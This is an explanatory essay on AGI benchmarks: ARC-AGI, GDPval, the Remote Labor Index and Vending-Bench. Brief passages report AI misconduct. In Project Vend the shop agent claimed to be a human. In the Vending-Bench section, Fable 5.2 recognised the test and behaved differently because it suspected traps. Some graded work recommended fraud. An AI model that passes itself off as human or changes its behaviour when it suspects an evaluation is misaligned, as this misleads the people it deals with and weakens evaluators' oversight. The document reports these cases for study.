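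ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The earlier versions have a similar gap. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on a public set of version 1 puzzles, although 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one worker.

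### The scores

Version 1 remained difficult for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved roughly 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best competition entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. Several models now score 98.5%.

Scores on version 2 rose much faster. *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. By December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. Small systems have improved too. Faisal reports that the winning score in the competition, where entries must run offline on limited hardware, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

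The best score on version 3 rose from near zero to perfect in eight months. The table lists results from ARC Prize's standard setup separately from those with the provider adapter, which uses a developer's own memory features.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch) | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
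| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79–81% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Mowshowitz gave Fable 5.2's score in the standard setup as 79% in November, and Faisal gives it as 81.2%, from ARC Prize's December results. The model's higher score comes from ARC Prize's results page, which doesn't name the setup. That score is so far above the standard one that it must come from the adapter.

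### Efficient learning or training for the format

ARC Prize suspects that developers' training covered the first two versions, "either incidentally or intentionally". *ARC-AGI-3* explains how this could happen without anyone seeing the private puzzles. A model can invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few puzzles of that kind are really new to it.

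The paper's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive ARC puzzles as arrays of digits that stand for colours. The prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those digits. The model had clearly been trained on some ARC data. But it could have learned the colour code from public web pages about the benchmark, so this doesn't show that Google trained it on large numbers of puzzles.

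For version 3, ARC Prize tried to make such preparation less useful. It published only 25 games and kept 110 private, and the private games have harder and mostly different mechanics. It also tested whether games were distinct. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

An early experiment suggested that this had worked, because strategies people had designed for some games did not help with others. Researchers built software around Claude Opus 4.6 using three public games, then ran it on others. The score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

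By September, GPT-6 Astra was solving nearly all the private games. It must have learned each game's rules while playing, unless the games had leaked, a risk that ARC Prize considers small. It used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it won, but found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. In the replays, Astra wrote notes in a compact code of its own, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate test with programming tools, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added code for combat and for predicting moving patrols, and checked the predictions against what happened.

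This is good evidence of efficient learning within each game. Chollet's definition, however, also counts what a system experienced beforehand, and the ARC-AGI-3 score does not. If OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of similar games, the definition would give it less credit for learning one more, but its score would be the same. ARC Prize wants to report only systems that have had no special preparation, but it can't inspect the training data of commercial models. (People don't start from nothing either, as many of the human testers had presumably played video games.)

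A system can also combine learning during the test with training beforehand. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition system that never trains on the test games. It tries short sequences of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. But for each of the two competitions, one selected entry also used a model trained with reinforcement learning. Frieder's best entry scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard. Frieder credits many design and training choices, none decisive on its own.

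A stricter test would count all the data a system has ever used. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on ARC puzzles in an hour and a half. It scored 44% on version 1's public puzzles and 7% on version 2. Vakde argues that ARC remains unsolved as a test of data efficiency, excluding large language models and systems that rely on masses of synthetic puzzles. Faisal mentions a larger model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, that has since reached 35.69% on version 2. That is far below Astra's 95.8%, and a model trained from scratch may still have used synthetic data.

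Testing models on other kinds of unfamiliar tasks would help settle the question. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on version 2 but 7.8% on version 3, so its skill at the grids did not carry over to the games, at least in the standard setup. However, OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data cutoff. This is some evidence of wider ability, though the model could have read a great deal about the original Slay the Spire.

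*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the possibility that ARC-AGI measures aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Reports about GPT-6.2 Astra lend this some support. The model scored perfectly at inferring the unstated goals of games, but according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, it has great difficulty working out what its users want. This evidence comes from users' impressions rather than a controlled test, but it is what one would expect if the skill were narrow. Marcus was pleased to see Astra build symbolic models of the games, an approach he has long advocated, and thinks the main unknown is how robust that ability is.

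### Why one model has two scores

In July, OpenAI argued that the standard setup was holding its models back. The setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it excludes developer-specific settings from official scores to keep comparisons fair.

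The dispute grew when Astra came out. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributed Astra's higher score to the adapter, the software around the model. But the adapter contains no knowledge of the games and only lets the model keep its earlier thoughts, as the human testers could. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting turned off, far more than it scored in the standard setup at maximum effort. Astra therefore probably lost most of its points in the standard setup because it forgot its earlier thoughts, not because it couldn't work out the rules.

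The standard score still measures something useful, because deciding what to write down is a skill too. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about ten points in the standard setup but trails it slightly with the adapter. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and no model has yet done so. Tracking progress requires comparing scores from the same setup. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the standard score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Comparing 7.8% with 99.9% would combine the effect of a better model with the effect of a better memory.

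Both scores count only moves in the game, so they leave out the cost of thinking. Astra learned from fewer moves than most people, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they finished.

ARC Prize reads the results as real progress towards generalisation. It also thinks recent AI proofs in mathematics, including that of the Riemann hypothesis, draw on the same abilities to set goals, plan, remember and explore. In March, however, *ARC-AGI-3* had argued that AI reasoning remains tied to fields where models have extensive knowledge and get exact feedback. Mathematics is such a field, so the proofs don't refute that claim. The results on the games are harder to reconcile with it, because the games require so little knowledge, unless developers gave the models relevant experience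 in training.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. High scores at launch, before developers have had time to prepare, would be strong evidence that models can learn unfamiliar kinds of task. Low scores would be harder to interpret. Success on ARC-AGI-3 may have depended on that test's format, or coming up with new ideas may be a separate ability.

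## The case for grading AI on paid professional work

In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, machines would have to be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay. The share of those jobs they can do acceptably would measure progress towards human-level AI.

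If general intelligence means being able to do what people do, testers should sample those activities, and paid work is the best documented of them. Clients and employers have already decided which tasks are worth doing and what counts as finishing them, so testers don't need a theory of which mental abilities matter. Paid work also combines abilities that test suites separate. Someone preparing a financial report has to understand the request, find the right figures, calculate correctly, notice what is missing and present the result clearly. A serious mistake at any stage can make the report useless.

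A collection of narrow programs, one for each job, could in principle pass the test without being generally intelligent. Nilsson wanted researchers to build systems that could learn many jobs instead, as people do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, give a reason to expect generality from a system that does well on a broad enough sample of work. Electronic calculators replaced human calculators but couldn't learn other jobs, as those people could. An AI that could do all current remote work, without overfitting to it, would probably have many of people's general skills and could learn new jobs as they appeared. Chollet's objection still partly applies, because finished work doesn't show how much practice a system needed.

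OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, which Miserendino, Wang and colleagues published in February 2025, was an early attempt to score AI by the price of work. It consists of more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, with payouts totalling $1 million. In some jobs the model had to write code, which automatic tests checked. In others it had to choose between freelancers' proposals, as a manager would. A model was credited with a job's full payout if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned about $400,000. The money was hypothetical, unlike in tests where an AI runs a real business. Software suits this method unusually well because a program can check whether code works. Programs can't reliably judge a floor plan or a sales presentation, so later benchmarks relied on human graders.

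### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's attempt to sample digital work across the US economy. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. GPT-4o judged whether each task in a government database of occupations was digital, and the researchers gave more weight to important and frequent tasks. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

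Professionals in those occupations then wrote tasks based on their own work. They had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and the professional's own finished work, called the deliverable. In one task, the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and has to prepare a quote for a client, using a spreadsheet of prices and looking up international standards online. After about five rounds of expert review per task, OpenAI had 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. It published 220 of them, five for each occupation. Tasks in the full set take professionals about seven hours on average.

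To grade a model, OpenAI shows the model's deliverable and the professional's, without labels, to another expert in the same occupation, who ranks them. Each comparison takes over an hour. The model's score is its win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the expert rates its work as better than the professional's or equally good. If the two were equally good on average, the model would win about as often as it lost, and its score would be 50%, or a little more because ties count.

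Even careful experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind. For instance, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate on the public tasks, at 47.6%. Graders particularly liked its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Among OpenAI's own models, the win rate rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached a win-or-tie rate of 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI.

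Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. When other experts re-examined the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but not as good as the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", which covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In 23% of the ratings, the new experts preferred GPT-5's version.

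Nor does a high win rate translate directly into time saved, because somebody has to check the work. On the public tasks, professionals needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professionals, which means it took about four and a half minutes. Suppose a professional tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. With a success rate of 39%, the average time is

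4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

so the professional works only about 1.12 times as fast as without AI. Using GPT-4o in the same way would take longer than not using AI at all. If the model succeeded 74% of the time and ran at the same speed, the professional would work about 1.8 times as fast. None of these estimates includes the cost of a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

### The Remote Labor Index

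Mazeika and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, started with projects that freelancers had already completed. They took Upwork's 64 categories of work and removed those that need physical labour, such as local photography, or a long wait for results, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also removed work that graders couldn't easily inspect in a web-based viewer, such as back-end programming. They then recruited 358 experienced freelancers, who sold them samples of past work for $41 each on average.

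After filtering these samples and adding some projects from other sources, the researchers had 240 projects in 23 categories. Professionals had spent over 6,000 hours on them, and the work was worth $143,991 in total. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another wanted "Singing in the Rain" arranged for a specific list of instruments. The researchers published only ten projects, to keep the others out of training data.

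An AI gets the client's brief and input files. Three human graders then compare its deliverable with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority of graders consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish, so they switched to grading each deliverable as a whole.

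The graders agreed 94.4% of the time in the first round, compared with 71% for GDPval, but agreement is easy when almost everything fails. Two graders who each accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time.

In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, completed six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed five, and GPT-5 completed four. Many of the failures were obvious. Some files were corrupt or empty, one video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and the same house looked different from one 3D view to the next. The successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, written reports and interactive charts.

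By July 2026 the best rate had risen to about 16%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the first published figure for Claude Fable 5, 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), explains that this figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

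Better models explain only part of the rise. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes an earlier budget of $30 per project, and Brand and Burnham report that the first tests had a one-hour time limit and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor if they needed one and more than 30 professional applications. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Because the models and the test setup changed together, nobody can say how much each contributed.

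The newest result is much higher. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for that model, equivalent to about 99 of the 240 projects, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8% in the same comparison. Even if the projects were a random sample of such work, Fable 5.2's score would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, but its 20-point lead is far larger. Hinchcliffe warns against reading the score as the share of the world's jobs that AI will eliminate, since the projects are a restricted selection and employment involves more than producing deliverables.

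Human grading makes these results slow and expensive to produce. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the graders with an AI agent that inspects the submitted files, and adjusted the agent's strictness to match human verdicts on older models. The agent then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the human graders' 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8% instead of 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why grading is hard. The brief called for a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude, misshapen 3D model. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice that the two don't match.

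### Why the two benchmarks gave such different results

In late 2025 and early 2026, a reader could conclude from GDPval that AI models were approaching or overtaking professionals, and from the Remote Labor Index that the same models were almost useless for finished work.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Professionals wrote them, based on their own work | Freelancers had already completed them |
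| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Graders' question | Which deliverable is better? | Would a reasonable client accept this? |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |

(GPT-5.2 used a higher reasoning setting on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index, which may explain a little of the difference.)

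Task length doesn't seem to be the main explanation, even though the freelance projects took about four times as long. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the human working time increased. Models could finish in minutes some coding and digital art projects that take people a long time, but they couldn't do some work that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music.

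The type of output probably matters more. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, which language models do well. The freelance projects lean towards multimedia because of how the researchers chose them, and models of that period were weak at checking their own visual and audio work, so they could miss errors such as a staircase that ends in mid-air. The agents also had to use less capable software because, according to Brand and Burnham, Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktop that the agents used. The early successes fit this explanation, since reports and charts need little visual checking and image generators can produce a logo directly.

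The grading standards also differ. GDPval's graders choose between unlabelled deliverables, while graders for the Remote Labor Index know which one is the professional's and might hold the AI's work to a higher standard. They also spend less time grading, about 11 minutes on average. But they found that 36% of the first AI deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupt files, and even a more lenient grader would have rejected most of those.

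Incomplete briefs probably explain little of the gap between scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, since the briefs in both are meant to be complete. Reviewers for the Remote Labor Index checked that each project came with everything needed to do it, and went back to the freelancers when something was missing. Vaguer instructions would probably lower the scores on both benchmarks. When OpenAI researchers cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find data in the reference files and how to format the result, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

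### Counting projects and counting money

Suppose an AI completes nine projects worth $100 each and fails one worth $5,000. Its automation rate is 90%, but it has done only $900 of the $5,900 worth of work, or 15%. If it instead failed one of the $100 projects and completed the rest, its automation rate would still be 90%, but it would have done 98% of the work by value.

The Remote Labor Index has a similar spread of prices, and Mazeika and colleagues report both the share of projects each AI agent completed and the money it earned. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 completed the same share of projects, but Sonnet's five were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858.

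A third figure, "autoflation", takes the AI's cost into account. It is the percentage by which the total bill falls if the client uses the cheaper of the freelancer and an AI that can do the work acceptably for each project. If the AI in the example costs $10 for each of the nine small projects, the bill falls from $5,900 to $5,090, a reduction of 14%. A model that costs more than a freelancer can therefore improve its automation rate without reducing the bill.

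GDPval also involves a choice of weights. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, so an occupation counts equally whether it employs ten thousand people or a million. A win also counts the same whatever the task's value, which ranges from about $13 to $4,114 in the public set.

Weighting projects by dollar value suits questions about economic effects and follows OpenAI's definition of AGI more closely, because that definition refers to economically valuable work. It is less suitable for judging generality. A few large projects can dominate the total, and a project may be expensive because it is long or because few people have the skill, not because it requires a wider range of abilities. Neither the automation rate nor the dollar total shows whether a system's successes are spread across all 23 categories or concentrated in a few, which would be more useful for judging generality.

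### What self-contained tasks leave out

Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but they don't think even a perfect score would show that AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained. A model gets one prompt, works alone and submits one set of files. An employee usually has to find out what the client wants, ask questions, respond to feedback and fit the work around company policies and other projects. Someone has already done much of that by the time a task reaches a benchmark. High scores would therefore suggest that professionals could delegate more of the execution and spend more of their time planning and checking, as many programmers already do.

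The designers accept much of this. Patwardhan and colleagues list the fully specified, one-shot format among GDPval's limitations and say they are working on versions with more interaction and realistic context. Mazeika and colleagues concede that an AI with a 100% automation rate might still do worse than people on the kinds of work they left out. They left these out because a benchmark has to give every model the same project, and a live client would behave differently each time. Brand and Burnham think the self-contained format is more realistic for freelancing than for office work, because freelancers often know little about the client's business.

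APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, tests models in a messier setting. It has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law that each take a professional about two hours. The model works in a file system that also contains duplicates, half-finished projects and documents about unrelated clients. One task is to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, when the files also include other countries' privacy laws. An AI grader checks each answer against a list of facts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score in February 2026, at 30%. But the tasks may not be typical of these professions, because the designers used AI models to help make them harder. The model also still can't ask anyone questions while it works.

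Newer benchmarks cover more industries. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra without a GDPval score but reported 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional workflows with verifiable outcomes. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9% and an overall score of 77.4%, while Astra has 42.6% and 73.1%. The gap between pass rates and overall scores suggests that models often do much of a task correctly but don't finish it. Tests on an employer's own tasks, such as those Hong describes, come closer to an actual workplace, but each covers only one organisation.

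Much paid work doesn't appear in any of these benchmarks. Their selection rules exclude physical jobs, and the Remote Labor Index also excludes tutoring, project management and other work that depends on dealing with people. GDPval leaves out tasks that require communication between people or extensive unwritten knowledge. These exclusions matter more for Nilsson's test than for a claim about digital tasks, because Nilsson's test counts jobs, and a manager who writes excellent reports but can't settle a dispute between two colleagues is not doing the job acceptably.

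The benchmarks deliberately leave out unpaid work because they measure economic value. Looking after one's own children, for example, requires patience, physical skill and a memory of what happened yesterday. Some abilities are also so common that nobody pays for them separately. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage, but this hardly affected its performance on GDPval, where every task starts afresh. A wide sample of paid tasks can therefore miss a weakness that a short test of a specific ability would reveal.

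In another respect, these benchmarks require more than general human ability. Mazeika and colleagues note that they compare AI with the whole remote workforce and all its specialisms, rather than with one well-educated person. Few freelancers could design a ring, arrange a song and animate an advertisement to a professional standard. Fable 5.2 may already be able to complete more of the 240 projects than any one person could, even though it fails most of them.

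## The case for counting the money an AI earns

In benchmarks of paid work, an AI gets an assignment that somebody has already defined. An alternative is to give it some money and let it decide what to sell, where to buy it and how much to charge. Its score is how much money it has at the end.

### A million dollars from an online shop

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed the best-known test of this kind in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023). An AI would have a few months to turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform. It would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. People would approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts, but the AI would do the rest.

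The best argument for the test is that making a profit requires many abilities at once. A well-designed product makes no money if the manufacturer overcharges for it or the advertising reaches the wrong people, and a sound plan may have to change when a competitor cuts its prices. Fortune (2023) described the test as a measure of the ability to set goals, plan and carry out complex tasks. The test also needs no answer key or expert panel, because customers judge the work by deciding whether to spend their own money. A developer can't train a model on the answers in advance, since suppliers, customers and competitors react to what the AI does.

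Suleyman writes that he doesn't want to know whether a machine "is intelligent as such", only what it can achieve in the world. A system that passed his test would have what he calls artificial capable intelligence, a stage before AGI. In 2023 he thought this could be as little as two years away. In January 2026 he was still describing it as the next milestone to watch for, according to *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026).

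### Profits and economic growth as thresholds

OpenAI and Microsoft once attached a much larger sum to AGI. Their partnership gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI achieved AGI, so they needed a way to tell when that had happened. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information on the companies' 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

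The $100 billion figure was based on what investors could claim, not on an estimate of what a general intelligence would earn. It is a flawed measure of ability because profit also depends on competition. A company could make $100 billion by selling a moderately useful assistant to billions of people, or make very little from a far more capable system if rivals sold equally good ones at cost.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel's role ended in April 2026, when a new agreement made OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's "technology progress". Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead.

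In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella dismissed AI companies' own announcements of AGI and said the real benchmark would be the world economy growing at 10% a year. At that rate, output doubles in a little over seven years, compared with 23 years at 3%.

Economic growth is harder to inflate than profit, because a company can raise its profits by taking customers from a rival without adding to total output. But growth is a late and indirect sign of what AI can do. Businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology, while spending on data centres adds to output before the AI inside them has done any useful work. Growth also couldn't identify a general system, since thousands of specialised ones might produce the same increase. Nadella's growth criterion is therefore better suited to measuring what AI has done for the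 economy than to identifying general intelligence.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has built a much smaller test that any model can take. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the original version, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine and has to order stock, set prices and cover a daily fee. Each task is easy, but a run takes more than 20 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and mistakes can accumulate.

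Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on tangents in what Petersson calls "meltdown" loops, from which they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to when a model's context window (the text it can consider at once) filled up, so a lack of memory probably didn't cause them.

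The current version is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. The model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It searches for suppliers, orders by email and moves deliveries from storage to the machine, which costs $2 a day to keep in place. If it fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or change the terms after making an attractive offer, reliable ones can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count.

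The table gives averages over five or six runs, taken from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It includes the fee for using the model where the company states it.

| Model | Developer | Final balance | Cost of running the model for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 | – |
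| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 | $476 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 | – |

Scores have risen quickly. Grok 4.3, a predecessor of Grok 4.7, finished with $35. Andon Labs finds that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers.

The final balance leaves out what the AI costs. Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol would shrink from $1,087 to $381 if both had to pay their own fees out of their earnings. A human shopkeeper's living costs would count against the business in the same way.

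The benchmark also lacks a proper human baseline. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's balance. But that figure was calculated by assuming about $206 a day for 302 days, not measured by having people run the simulated machine. It shows that models could do much better, but not whether they already do better than an ordinary person would.

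### Shops with real customers

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real money in Project Vend. A modified version of Claude, called Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Employees also talked it into selling tungsten cubes, small and heavy blocks of metal, at a substantial loss, and the shop lost money over time.

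For the second phase, the companies gave Claudius newer models and better business tools, and added another AI agent as its chief executive. Claudius lost money in far fewer weeks, though employees could still persuade it to make poor decisions.

A trial at the Wall Street Journal's offices also used one agent to run the kiosk and another to act as chief executive, but it went worse. According to Futurism, the AI started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. So putting a second AI in charge isn't a reliable safeguard.

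By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, while Andon Labs may help with ordering and restocking for a fee. A talk recorded by AI Engineer (2026) describes the company's expansion that year to a San Francisco store and a Stockholm café, whose AI managers advertised jobs, interviewed candidates and hired people. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* reports that an agent called Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and lost money on an event it held for strategic exposure. Sales alone don't show whether Mona's business was profitable, because they leave out spending on wages, rent and stock.

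Real shops test skills that a simulation can miss, such as dealing with customers who try to trick the shopkeeper for fun. But they make it hard to compare models, because a café in Stockholm and a kiosk in a newsroom have different customers, costs and amounts of human help. People may also visit a shop because an AI runs it, and that extra business would disappear if every shop had an AI manager.

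### From profit to general intelligence

A program that trades shares on tiny price differences could make a fortune without being able to do anything else. A very capable system will earn nothing if it has no capital or customers and can't sign a contract. Suleyman's test removes some of these obstacles by providing money and people to sign the documents, but passing it then partly reflects that help.

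Hackaday (2023) also objects that most people would fail the test and that a simple spreadsheet script that picked mutual funds could pass it, given enough time. If most people would fail, failure can't show that a system lacks general human ability. The spreadsheet objection is weaker because Suleyman sets a deadline, and at a return of 7% a year, $100,000 takes 34 years to become $1 million.

A deadline doesn't rule out luck, however. Suppose a system has no business skill and simply makes fair bets until it has either $1 million or nothing. Fair bets don't change the average amount of money a gambler ends up with, so if p is the probability of reaching $1 million,

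p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $100,000,

which gives p = 1/10. The size and order of the bets make no difference. If twenty developers each entered one such system, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of them passed.

Repeating the test makes it much easier to rule out luck. The probability of three lucky successes in three independent trials is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. But the developer has to announce the trials in advance and report every failure, because in thirty attempts luck alone would produce three or more successes 59% of the time. The trials also have to be independent. Three shops that sell the same fashionable product would probably succeed or fail together.

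Suleyman's original rules exclude most gambling, because the AI has to earn its money on a retail platform. The 2026 version that Agarwal quotes only requires an agent to "legally" turn $100,000 into $1 million, so a lucky bet on share prices would qualify.

Luck affects Vending-Bench 2 scores less than it would affect a single million-dollar trial, because Andon Labs averages several runs for each model. Every model starts with $500. A system that made only fair bets would average no more than that over many runs, so luck can't plausibly explain Astra's average of $15,515, which has a margin of $1,074 either way. Small differences between models are less reliable. Claude Opus 5 averaged only $245 more than Claude Opus 4.7, which is less than the margin on either score ($2,094 and $1,181).

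Testing models under equal conditions doesn't show that the skill is general, though, and comparisons with other benchmarks suggest that much of it isn't. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 scores five points higher than Astra on an index that combines many tests. Yet it made about a third as much money as Astra from the vending machine. Hong notes that its successor, Fable 5.2, is one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. But Fable 5.2 came 12th on Vending-Bench 2.

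新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes what went wrong for Fable 5.2. It recognised the benchmark and remembered details from the paper about it, including how the simulation models demand. When a supplier closed or a customer complained, it suspected a test. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices.

This could be a real weakness in commercial judgement, since a shopkeeper who always orders too little will do badly anywhere. Or Fable 5.2 may have been cautious only because it knew that the suppliers were simulated and might be traps. A trial in a real shop would help separate these explanations. Several good years with a vending machine mainly show that a model can run that one business, so for a claim about general intelligence, a tester would also want to see the same model succeed in several unrelated businesses, ideally ones its developer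 couldn't predict.

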